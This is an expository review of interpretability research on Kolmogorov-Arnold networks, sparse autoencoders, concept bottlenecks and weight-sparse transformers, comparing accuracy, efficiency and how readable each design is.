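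In the simplest model, Alice fixes every function in the network except one, so she chooses most of the formula before training begins. The KAN learns the remaining function well.

In the next model, the true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the energy and α and λ are settings of the model. The KAN reaches 98.7% accuracy. Alice sees mostly straight lines and parabolas, so she allows only those, and accuracy rises to 98.9%. The resulting formula is

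1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a researcher might drop the small terms and round the other coefficients to small integers to get close to the true formula. But the result depends on how she first scales the equation, and the data alone don't determine the scaling. If she makes the coefficient of λ equal to 2, the main terms are 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41, which round to the correct formula, αE + 2λ − 2. If she makes the coefficient of αE equal to 1, they are αE + 2.14λ − 2.59, which round to αE + 2λ − 3.

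The hardest model has the boundary λ cosh(p) = E + eᵖ, where cosh(p) is the average of eᵖ and e⁻ᵖ. Alice's first network reaches only about 75% accuracy, so she tries a larger one and gets 98.4%. Automatic replacement gives a long formula with 97.1% accuracy. If she guesses that the curves for p are cosh functions, she gets a shorter formula with 96.9%, and using parabolas instead gives 95.4%. Even with the correct guess, her formula contains several squared terms and a coefficient of 2,572, and looks nothing like the true one. The KAN does correctly ignore a fourth input that has no effect on the boundary.

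In both case studies, the plots clearly showed which inputs mattered and made it easy to test a guess about a formula, but a person still had to supply the guess.

### The same data can give different formulas

Retraining a KAN from a different random start can produce a different formula. In one of Liu and colleagues' artificial datasets, one run found a relation among three variables and another found a relation between two others. Both relations were true, so the runs complemented each other. More often, the different formulas are competing explanations of the same data.

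Several named functions can fit the same learned spline. Between −0.5 and 0.5, tanh(x) and arctan(x) never differ by more than 0.0016, so a small change in the spline can determine which one fits better. At x = 3, however, tanh(x) is 0.995 and arctan(x) is 1.249. The choice hardly affects accuracy on the original data, but it can greatly change the formula's results outside that range.

The standard software makes this worse by fitting each edge in isolation, as Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. A slightly wrong function early in the network distorts the values that every later edge receives. The paper's greedy method instead judges each replacement by its effect on the whole network. It takes the most important remaining spline, tries each of 25 named functions in its place, briefly retrains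 the network each time, and keeps the function that gives the lowest error before moving on to the next spline.

They tested this on ten physics equations from Feynman's lectures, varying the network's width, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of pruning rounds. They also tried FastKAN, which builds its curves from bell-shaped bumps instead of splines. The table shows the median squared error of the extracted formulas for four of the equations. Errors aren't comparable across rows.

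| Equation | Splines, isolated | FastKAN, isolated | Splines, greedy | FastKAN, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| I.12.4 | 0.00038 | 0.00033 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |
| II.34.29a | 0.00022 | 0.00003 | 0.00067 | 0.00049 |

Sovrano and colleagues report that median error fell by 13.6% to 99.8% compared with the standard method. These figures use whichever method did best on each of the ten equations, which was FastKAN with isolated fitting for three of them. Greedy selection reduced the error by 63% to 99.8% on the other seven, but it made the error two to three times as large on equation II.34.29a.

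The standard method can also be very sensitive to the random start. On I.13.4, its squared error over three runs averaged 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210. With greedy selection, the average was 0.74 and the standard deviation 0.39.

These results show that greedy selection usually produces formulas with more reliable predictions, but not that it produces the same formula each time. Two runs can have equally low errors and different formulas, as the identities for multiplication illustrate. Sovrano and colleagues compared the formulas only by eye, and suggest measuring how far they agree in future work.

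Greedy selection also takes a lot of computation, since trying 25 functions for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per edge. The researchers didn't give the standard method the same amount of computation. They also tested a version that uses less computation and learns which functions to use during training, but at their standard settings it produced no usable result on two of the ten equations.

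### Training with named functions from the start

The splines a network learns in training need not resemble any named function, which may make it hard to extract a formula afterwards. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) puts named functions into the network during training. In S2KAN, the design it proposes, each edge function is a sum of candidates, which include named functions such as sin(x) and log|x|, simple polynomial and wave terms, and a spline. Each candidate has a gate that training can open or close, and the training loss adds a penalty for every parameter behind an open gate. A spline has many parameters, so its gate stays open only if the spline improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

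They also propose symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active edge functions that a short sum of named functions can match. In the table, an edge function counts as matched if a single named function fits it with a typical error of up to 10% of the edge function's standard deviation. R² is the share of the variation in the test data that the model predicts.

| Task | KAN: R² | KAN: parameters | KAN: fidelity | S2KAN: R² | S2KAN: parameters | S2KAN: fidelity |
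|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 0.911 | 450 | 14% | 0.912 | 104 | 33% |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 6,720 | 26% | 0.894 | 76 | 82% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 375 | 13% | 0.937 | 37 | 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 450 | 3% | 0.682 | 61 | 25% |

On real data, at most about a quarter of an ordinary KAN's curves match any single named function, and replacing the rest would change what the network computes. A much larger share of S2KAN's curves match, with little loss of accuracy. Its predictions can also be more sensible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the ordinary KAN predicted a noticeable loss of strength for 63.5% of recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN.

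The comparison favours S2KAN in two ways. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that the functions used to measure fidelity overlap with those S2KAN trains on. The ordinary KANs also kept all their edges, so they apparently weren't pruned with Liu and colleagues' method, which might have simplified their curves.

S2KAN is also less accurate than the ordinary KAN on some problems. On data from sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, it explained only 95% of the variation with one hidden layer, and 80% when that layer included a multiplication node. The ordinary KAN fitted the formula almost perfectly in both cases. In a simulated food chain, S2KAN's error in predicting the next step was about five times the ordinary KAN's, and its typical long-run behaviour was not chaotic, although it should have been. A weaker penalty on parameters reduced these problems but left more parameters in the network.

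### Why larger networks are harder to read

Bagrow and Bongard's tests on known formulas show that an ordinary KAN quickly becomes unreadable as it grows. They fitted ten formulas, eight of which have only one variable, with networks of three sizes. This time they allowed sums of two named functions and an error of 1%. The median fidelity was 100% with no hidden nodes, 17% with three hidden nodes, and 7% with an additional node for multiplication, although the larger networks were still extremely accurate.

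With one input and no hidden nodes, the single curve has to be the formula. A hidden layer removes this restriction, because one edge function can compensate for an odd curve in the one before it. For example, a network can compute x⁶ by squaring and then cubing, or by cubing and then squaring. All such combinations give the same training error, so minimising that error does not favour the version that people would recognise.

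The number of curves also grows quickly. A KAN with ten inputs, three hidden layers of ten nodes and one output has 310 edge functions. A person could look at plots of them all in an afternoon, but writing the network as a formula means substituting every layer into the next, and there are 10,000 paths from an input to the output.

The main difficulty is interpreting the hidden nodes. An edge function after the first layer is a curve plotted against a hidden node's value, so we can interpret the curve only if we know what that value means. In the multiplication network, node B is x² + y², the squared distance from the origin. If B were instead a sum of odd-looking curves of thirteen inputs, the next plot would still show clearly how the output changes with B, but B would not be a quantity we recognize. Very different inputs could also give the same B, and the next function would then give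 the same output for all of them.

A hidden node may turn out to be a quantity scientists already have a name for. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding velocities in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv), which equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call the sum inside the tanh rapidity, and Liu and colleagues suggest that someone could discover it by reading a KAN. However, their pruned network has two hidden nodes and the rapidity formula needs only one, so the network must have computed the answer at least partly in another way.

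Named edge functions don't solve this problem. Bagrow and Bongard traced how an S2KAN predicts the effect of age on the strength of one concrete mix. The most important of the 32 hidden nodes receives a linear function of log-age plus two wave terms. This node accounts for 14.2 of the predicted 24.7 megapascals of strength gained between day 3 and day 365, and the other nodes account for the rest. Every function along this path has a name, but the wave terms only help produce a suitable curve over this range and don't mean that concrete strengthens in cycles. Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that a network made only of simple named functions can still add up to an unwieldy formula.

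The obvious remedy is to keep the network small. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) starts with a network that is larger than necessary and removes edges during training. It reports that removing edges isn't enough by itself, and that training also has to choose the depth. The method therefore gives each layer its own output, learns which one to use, and discards every layer after it. This leaves fewer curves to read and fewer unnamed quantities between them, but a person still has to work out what the remaining hidden nodes represent.

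## Do Kolmogorov-Arnold networks match standard networks on images and text?

Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) as more accurate and easier to interpret than ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Their evidence for better accuracy came from small scientific and function-fitting problems. In later experiments on images and text, MLPs have mostly been more accurate.

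### The original scaling claim

Suppose that a KAN with smooth edge functions can represent the target function exactly. If cubic splines with G intervals replace those edge functions, the error is at most

C · G⁻⁴.

Doubling G therefore divides this bound by 16. In a network of fixed shape, the number of parameters P grows roughly in proportion to G, so the error falls as P⁻⁴ regardless of the number of inputs.

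This rate is unusually fast for functions of many variables. If we know only that a function of d variables has four bounded derivatives, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε typically grows as ε^(−d/4). With 100 inputs, halving the error takes 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as many parameters. Mathematicians call this rapid growth with d the curse of dimensionality. Under the KAN bound, halving the error takes only 19% more parameters.

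The constant C depends on the target and on how the KAN represents it, so C can still grow with the number of inputs. If C doubled with every input, 100 inputs would multiply it by 2¹⁰⁰, and compensating for that would again take 2²⁵ times as many parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on five artificial functions known to have smooth KAN representations. The KANs' errors fell at close to the predicted rate, while the MLPs' errors fell more slowly and then levelled off.

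### What if there is no smooth representation?

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that KANs can't escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They consider all functions of d variables whose values and derivatives up to order n never exceed 1 in size. A KAN design that can approximate every one of these functions to within ε needs at least

P ≥ c · (ε₀/ε)^(d/4n)

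parameters when ε is below a threshold ε₀. Neither c nor ε₀ depends on d. With n = 4 and an error 16 times smaller than the threshold, the minimum is c · 2^(d/4), which doubles with every four extra inputs.

The proof has three steps:

1. Place small bumps at Nᵈ grid points, each of which can be present or absent. Every combination of bumps is a function in the class, so the design must be able to approximate them all. As ε shrinks, the bumps can be smaller and N can grow.
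2. Rewrite the KAN as an ordinary network. A cubic spline is a sum of shifted copies of max(0, x)³, so an MLP with that activation can reproduce the KAN exactly, using at most the order of P² parameters.
3. Apply a known limit, which says that an MLP with W parameters can produce every combination for at most the order of W² points. So Nᵈ can be at most the order of P⁴.

The theorem covers KANs made only of splines, so it leaves out the fixed smooth curve that Liu and colleagues add to each edge. It also doesn't show that MLPs are better. Liu and colleagues had already acknowledged that KANs can't avoid the curse of dimensionality on every smooth function. MLPs, like KANs, can avoid it on favourable targets. Earlier work cited by Ni and colleagues shows that for functions built as a tree of smooth two-variable functions, an MLP wired to match the tree needs only on the order of (d − 1) ·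 ε^(−2/n) units.

Their experiments give a better idea of when a KAN helps. Each artificial target was a sum of curves, each applied to a weighted sum of s inputs. When s was 1, KANs were far more accurate than MLPs with the same number of parameters. When s was larger, their lead shrank sharply, and MLPs were often more accurate in the comparisons with the fewest parameters. But for parabolas with 16 inputs, KANs were ahead again at 100,000 parameters, the largest size tested.

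So a KAN has the clearest advantage when each input matters separately. This might be true of some scientific measurements, but a single pixel means little without its neighbours. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the MLPs were more accurate at every budget:

| Maximum parameters | MLP | Spline-only KAN |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5% | 54.8% |
| 20,000 | 94.9% | 89.6% |
| 100,000 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

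### Comparisons at equal size

Each edge function has several parameters, so a KAN with as many parameters as an MLP has to be much narrower. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two designs at equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of arithmetic. KANs did better at representing symbolic formulas, but MLPs generally did better on images, text, audio and standard machine-learning datasets.

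They then gave the MLPs learned spline activations. With these, the MLPs matched or beat the KANs on formulas, but their results on the other tasks changed little. The KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come mainly from the splines rather than from having a separate curve on every connection.

Newer comparisons are more mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher test accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 structured datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), MLPs were slightly but consistently more accurate, though the best KAN was much smaller than the best MLP and trained faster.

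Some of the disagreement probably comes from how carefully researchers tune the MLP. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) uses networks to find low-energy states of a twisted physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. Changing the MLP's activation function and tuning its learning rate reduced the gap to less than 0.0001. Which network reached the lower energy then depended on whether the researchers limited the number of passes through the data or the running time.

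### Images

MLPs and the original KANs treat an image as a long list of pixels. A convolutional network instead slides small grids of weights across the image, so it can detect the same edge or texture anywhere. A convolutional KAN replaces each of those weights with a learned curve.

In *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025) built KAN versions of three convolutional networks: AlexNet for ImageNet, LeNet for MNIST, and a one-dimensional network for a table of biological data about drugs.

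| | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: KAN | MNIST: ordinary | MNIST: KAN | Drugs: ordinary | Drugs: KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.6% | 42.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 47.6% | 45.1% |
| Parameters | 61.1M | 39.8M | 0.06M | 0.08M | 7.8M | 6.3M |
| Operations per input | 714M | 1,612M | 0.4M | 3.3M | 38M | 80M |
| Time per input | 1.8 ms | 7.4 ms | 0.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Training time | about 3 days | 48 days | 889 s | 981 s | 6,451 s | 10,646 s |

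The KAN nearly matched LeNet on MNIST, but it was 14 points behind AlexNet on ImageNet. This gap is hard to attribute to the curves alone, because the KAN had about a third fewer parameters and Dahal and colleagues didn't train the ordinary AlexNet themselves. The ImageNet training times aren't directly comparable either, since the researchers estimated the three-day figure from the original AlexNet report.

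The measured speeds are better evidence. The KANs took 2.5 to 4 times as long per input as the standard networks on all three tasks, even where they had fewer parameters. More flexible curves didn't help much. In a separate MNIST experiment, increasing the grid size from 4 to 8 raised average accuracy by 0.19 points and the amount of arithmetic by 77%. Increasing it further to 16 lowered accuracy.

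### Sharing the curves

Yang and Wang's Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer (2024) changes the design to make it practical for larger image models. In place of splines, it uses ratios of polynomials, which need only a few multiplications and additions. It also divides a layer's inputs into groups and gives all the inputs in a group the same curve:

x′ⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ · R₍g₎(xᵢ).

Here R₍g₎ is the curve for the group that input i belongs to, and wⱼᵢ is an ordinary weight. This turns most of the computation back into matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do efficiently. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, describe the design's ImageNet results as strong for its size and the amount of arithmetic it uses. Speed remained a problem, however, and *FlashKAT* (2025) is devoted to the design's performance bottlenecks.

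The changes also remove much of what made KANs readable. In the original design, each connection can have its own curve shape, but here all the connections from a group share one shape and differ only in their weights. The few shared curves are easy to plot, but the weights are as hard to interpret as those in an MLP.

For example, one of the language models that Alves and Vicente tested has six layers, each applying eight shared curves at two points, for a total of 96. A person could read these curves in an hour, but about 7 million ordinary weights combine their outputs.

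### Predicting text

Alves and Vicente trained small language models on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children. They changed only the feed-forward blocks and trained each of the four main designs from ten random starts. All four had about 13.8 million parameters.

SwiGLU is an improved MLP block common in large language models. Both KAN designs share curves within groups, but one uses cubic polynomials and the other uses ratios of polynomials. BLiMP and its supplement mainly test grammar, and EWoK tests basic knowledge of the world. Guessing scores 50% on all three.

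| Feed-forward block | Loss | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% | 50.2% |
| KAN, polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
| KAN, ratios | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Plain MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% | 49.8% |

Both KANs predicted text slightly better than the plain MLP, but not as well as SwiGLU. The differences in loss were small but very consistent across the ten runs. Lower loss didn't consistently lead to better benchmark scores. The KAN with ratios beat the plain MLP by 0.7 points on BLiMP, a statistically significant difference, but the plain MLP did best on the supplement. Every model was close to guessing on EWoK, so those scores don't show which design is better.

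The KAN with a separate spline on every connection did worse, scoring about 59% on BLiMP in a faster version of the tests, compared with about 63% for the designs in the table. Its size may have put it at a disadvantage, since in a companion experiment it had 9.8 million parameters and the MLP had 11.6 million. Even so, the only KANs that performed about as well as MLPs here were those without a separate curve for each connection.

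MLPs also did better in larger experiments. At about 125 million parameters, a KAN that used a tiny network for each curve had a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, compared with 16.58 for an MLP model. At 286 million, the better of two KANs with shared ratios had a loss of 0.890 bits per byte of web text, compared with 0.846 for SwiGLU. Continuing the KAN's training to twice as many steps, with gentler settings, lowered its loss to 0.862. These were all single training runs, and the web-text runs were short, so a KAN could still catch up with more training.

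### Equal arithmetic, slower networks

The shared-curve blocks do nearly the same amount of arithmetic as an MLP block, but they take much longer to run. On an Nvidia A6000 GPU, the polynomial version took 5.5 times as long as the MLP and the ratio version 4.5 times as long. In a test on an Apple chip, the polynomial block spent about 90% of its time evaluating the curves. The software had an optimised routine for matrix multiplication but not for this step. Compiling the whole block halved its running time but left it 4.6 times slower than the MLP.

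A whole model slows down less than its feed-forward blocks, because the attention layers take the same time as before. The table shows how long each companion model took to train for 8,000 steps on the Apple chip.

| Model | Training | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 562 s | 309 ms |
| SwiGLU | 600 s | 321 ms |
| KAN, shared ratios | 826 s | 381 ms |
| KAN, separate splines | 1,085 s | 613 ms |
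| KAN, shared polynomials | 1,246 s | 550 ms |

Dedicated chips could considerably reduce the computation that splines need. At any input, only four of the bumps that make up a cubic spline are nonzero, but a GPU usually computes all of them. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) quote a standard formula by which this takes 1,563 operations for a spline with 50 intervals. They calculate that a chip with the bump values stored in memory would need only six multiplications per edge, however many intervals there are. That is still six times as many as an ordinary connection needs, and the chip would help only after training.

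### Inspecting 884,736 curves

Alves and Vicente also examined the curves in the KAN with separate splines. They trained a model of about 10 million parameters on 57,000 exchanges with a chatbot that has the personality of a fish. Each of the model's six feed-forward blocks connects 384 inputs directly to 384 outputs, which makes 147,456 curves per block and 884,736 in total. They could reconstruct every curve exactly.

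They counted a curve as clearly nonlinear if subtracting the best-fitting straight line left a remainder more than a tenth of the curve's size. 87.8% of the curves met this threshold, and only 0.4% were inactive. Four basic shapes accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves.

These figures are weak evidence of what the model learned. The researchers repeated the analysis on BabyLM and compared the trained KAN with one that had random weights. The last row of the table counts the curves, among the 50 most active in each layer, that one of six simple functions fits almost perfectly.

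| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly nonlinear | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variation captured by four shapes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simple function fits | 92.8% | 64.3% |

The first three rows are almost the same with and without training, and only the last row clearly changes. The four-shape result follows largely from the design, because each spline has only two intervals and every curve is a mixture of the same six functions.

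That effect depends heavily on using such simple splines. In the fish model, simple functions fitted 97% of the most active curves when the splines had two intervals, 18.7% when they had five and 13.3% when they had ten. Alves and Vicente attribute the drop to the splines being more flexible, and say that the three models reached comparable losses. But the losses were 0.288, 0.312 and 0.371, and elsewhere in the same work the spline KAN and the MLP differ by only 0.011. Poorer training could therefore explain part of the drop, particularly with ten intervals.

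### Removing the least active curves

The reconstructed curves did help the researchers find unneeded parts of the model. They removed the least active curves from the fish model and the least active neurons from its MLP counterpart. The table shows how much the loss rose in each case.

| Share removed | KAN, least active | KAN, random | MLP, least active | MLP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
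| 30% | 0.008 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.591 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.073 | 1.591 | 0.088 | 0.236 |

Removing 20% of the KAN's curves or 20% of the MLP's neurons barely reduced performance. Up to 30%, removing the MLP's least active neurons was no better than removing neurons at random. In the KAN, removing the least active curves was far better than removing random ones, so activity is a good guide to which curves are unimportant. The researchers can also measure a curve's activity from the curve alone, without running text through the model.

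### What would a person learn from the plots?

Looking at each of the 884,736 plots for one second would take more than ten days without a break. Removing the least active quarter would still leave over 660,000. A computer could sort them, though, so the number of plots isn't the main difficulty.

The bigger problem, as in any large KAN, is that the plots' axes have no names. Each plot shows how one coordinate of a block's output depends on one coordinate of its input, and either coordinate can mix several features, as the neurons did in the colour example of superposition.

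The plots do make the block easier to analyze and edit. Each output is a sum of 384 curves, so for any token a person can calculate exactly how much each input coordinate contributed. They can also edit one curve without changing the others. An MLP block has no such breakdown, because each neuron combines many inputs before applying the nonlinear function.

But a sum of separate curves can't multiply two inputs, which is why the multiplication network needed hidden nodes, and these feed-forward blocks have none. If the model has to detect that a subject is plural and a verb is in the present tense, and those facts are in different coordinates, one block can add up evidence for each but can't respond specifically to the combination. The model has to do this across several layers, where no single plot shows it. This restriction may be one reason the KAN with separate splines predicts text less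 well.

Alves and Vicente measured the shapes of the curves and acknowledge that claims about how the curves work together would need interventions. A good test would be to pick a simple behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", use the plots to predict which curves it depends on, and check whether removing those curves changes that choice and little else.

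## Is building interpretability in better than inspecting an ordinary network afterwards?

The main argument for building interpretability in is that the explanation matches the computation. If a network has to compute with the parts that people inspect, the description leaves out nothing the network used, and people know where to make an edit. A sparse autoencoder trained on an ordinary network afterwards has reconstruction error, so its explanation omits some of the information the network used.

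The arguments against building interpretability in are mostly practical. Designers have to choose the constraint before training, when they may not know what people will later want to ask. The constraint can make the network worse, as it did for Koh and colleagues' bird classifier and most of the codebook models. The most capable models are ordinary networks, so anyone who needs to understand one has to inspect it afterwards.

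Building interpretability in is less different from inspecting a network afterwards than it sounds, because many built-in designs also leave part of the model's computation unexplained. Steerling-8B's leftover term plays the same role as an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the part of the network's activity that the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a strict bottleneck with no side channel leaves nothing out, and its units can still carry more information than their names suggest.

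### How much does a sparse autoencoder miss?

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so it is hard to check whether an autoencoder has found them. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer with known units on TinyStories. Each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the block's output for a given token. That output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

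The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of the middle block, giving it the correct number of features in total and active at a time. They also trained a transcoder, which predicts a block's output from its input instead of from the output itself. For each true vector, they looked for the most similar vector each method had learned.

| | Normalised squared error | Average cosine similarity to true vectors |
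|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The autoencoder reproduced the sums quite accurately, but most of the parts it added together were wrong. A cosine similarity of 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees, is better than chance, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average roughly 0.24. It is still far from recovering the model's own vectors. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are the ones the network uses. The transcoder does better, presumably because it also receives the input that makes each neuron fire.

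The average gives equal weight to neurons that almost never fire and neurons that fire constantly, so the autoencoder may do better than this average on the neurons that matter most. An ordinary network may also have no single correct set of vectors to recover.

The same experiment gives some evidence for building interpretability in. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to tell texts that activate it from texts that don't. For 100 random neurons, its answers were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss. The experiment also compared the sparse model's neurons with the ordinary model's neurons, which researchers don't expect to be readable, rather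 than with features that a transcoder could extract from the ordinary model.

If someone already knows which property to look for and has labelled examples, a linear probe is the obvious alternative to a sparse autoencoder. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders do not consistently beat baseline methods on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders make more sense when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

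### Fitting a codebook to a finished model

Codebooks can also be applied to a model after training. In the cross-layer method, Garg, Yu and colleagues take a word's activation at one layer of a trained model and replace it with a single code. They then train a decoder to predict the activations a few layers later. The decoder also receives the original activations, so the codes don't have to contain all the information needed for the prediction.

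The researchers find the word that most influenced the model's prediction, then test that word's code by removing the code's direction from the model's representation of the whole text. They measure how much accuracy a separately trained classifier loses as a result. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, their method caused the largest loss in five, clustering in three, a single-layer codebook in two, and two kinds of sparse autoencoder in one each. The researchers' method beat the cross-layer autoencoder in 10 of the 12.

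The test has some problems. The classifier is not part of the language model, so its failure doesn't show that the model uses the direction. For film reviews with RoBERTa, accuracy fell to 6%. If the edit had only removed the information, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%, the rate for guessing, so the edit must have pushed most reviews to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The test may also have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because it removed the directions that the encoder reads rather than the decoder's directions, which make up the reconstruction.

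The human test compared the codebook with clustering, not with autoencoders. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews, and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with the codebook's word clouds and 54% with those from clustering. They also agreed with one another much more often about the codebook's clouds. Their agreement was so high that most of the wrong answers about those clouds probably came from about four reviews whose clouds misled nearly everyone.

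This is decent evidence that the codes are easier to read than clusters, though 19 reviews is very few. It is weaker evidence that the codes explain the prediction. Garg and colleagues found that the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative review and another in a positive one, and that 97% of the words assigned to the second code come from positive reviews. A word cloud for such a code can reveal the model's answer without showing how the model reached it.

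### Making an ordinary network correctable

A major attraction of concept bottlenecks is that people can correct them. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the same kind of correction in an ordinary network, using a small set of examples with concept labels. The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z at some layer.
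2. When a person supplies concept values c′, look for new activations z′ that agree with them but stay close to z, by minimising λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). Here L is the error on the concepts, d is a distance and λ sets the balance.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′.

Suppose the activations are (1, −2) and the probe's score for "hooked beak" is z₁ + z₂. The score is −1, which gives a probability of 27%. A birder who can see that the beak is hooked wants to raise the score to 3, which gives 95%. The smallest change to the activations that does this adds 2 to both numbers, giving (3, 0).

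Whether this helps depends on the later layers. If they use only z₁ − z₂, the result is 3 before and after the edit, so the correction has no effect. In that case, the probe found information about the beak, but in a direction that the later layers don't use.

Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the later layers to predict the right label from corrected activations. They leave the earlier layers unchanged, so the probe still works. The table shows AUC scores before anyone corrects a concept. The animal photographs have 85 concepts, and the chest x-rays have 13 findings from radiologists' reports.

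| Model | Animals: label | Animals: concepts | X-rays: label | X-rays: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network and probe | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.789 | 0.743 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.765 | 0.744 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.801 | 0.707 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.808 | 0.744 |

By this measure, the probes detect concepts about as well as the bottleneck does, unlike the probes on Koh and colleagues' standard models. But the x-ray bottleneck scored higher than the probe, 0.224 to 0.170, on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare conditions.

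Corrections did not help the ordinary x-ray network before fine-tuning, as in the beak example, but afterwards they helped it more than they helped the bottleneck. The fine-tuned network also did better than the bottleneck on the animal photographs, and the two were about equal on synthetic data whose labels depended only on the concepts. When the concept list was incomplete, the ordinary network did better than the bottleneck even without fine-tuning, and corrections made the post-hoc bottleneck worse.

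This is the best evidence here that correctability doesn't require a built-in bottleneck. But Laguna and colleagues compared their method only with joint bottlenecks, the kind that responded worst to corrections in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment. They report that the training scheme made little difference on their synthetic data, but an independent bottleneck might still have done better on the x-rays. The x-ray task is also unusually easy to correct, because the label is whether the x-ray shows any finding, and someone who fills in all 13 findings has more or less supplied the answer.

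The method needs far fewer concept labels than an ordinary bottleneck. On the synthetic data, it still worked with 0.5% of the original annotated set. A bottleneck trained on the same small set did much worse, but it couldn't use the examples that had task labels but no concept labels, which the ordinary network had already learned from. The post-hoc bottleneck is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same trained network. Corrections to it also became much less effective as the annotated set shrank.

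Fine-tuning falls between building interpretability in and inspecting an ordinary network afterwards, because it changes how the network computes its answers. Someone who wants to know how the original network works therefore can't study the fine-tuned one instead.

### Constraining connections instead of concepts

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from OpenAI that limits how many connections each neuron has, without prescribing any concepts or codes. A neuron with few connections has less opportunity to mix unrelated features. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

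The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while everything else stayed fixed at its average activation. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

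Some of these circuits are simple enough to follow completely. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

A circuit for closing nested lists averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a longer list would dilute the signal until the model no longer detected the nesting. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size is, because they predicted a mistake they hadn't seen.

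Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, in both training and use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say that such networks are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They chose the three circuits they studied by hand because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread across several neurons.

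A later test shows how far the models are from being fully readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a short rule describing when each weight matters. They set the weight to zero, had a language model write rules describing where predictions changed most, and then restored the weight only where a rule applied.

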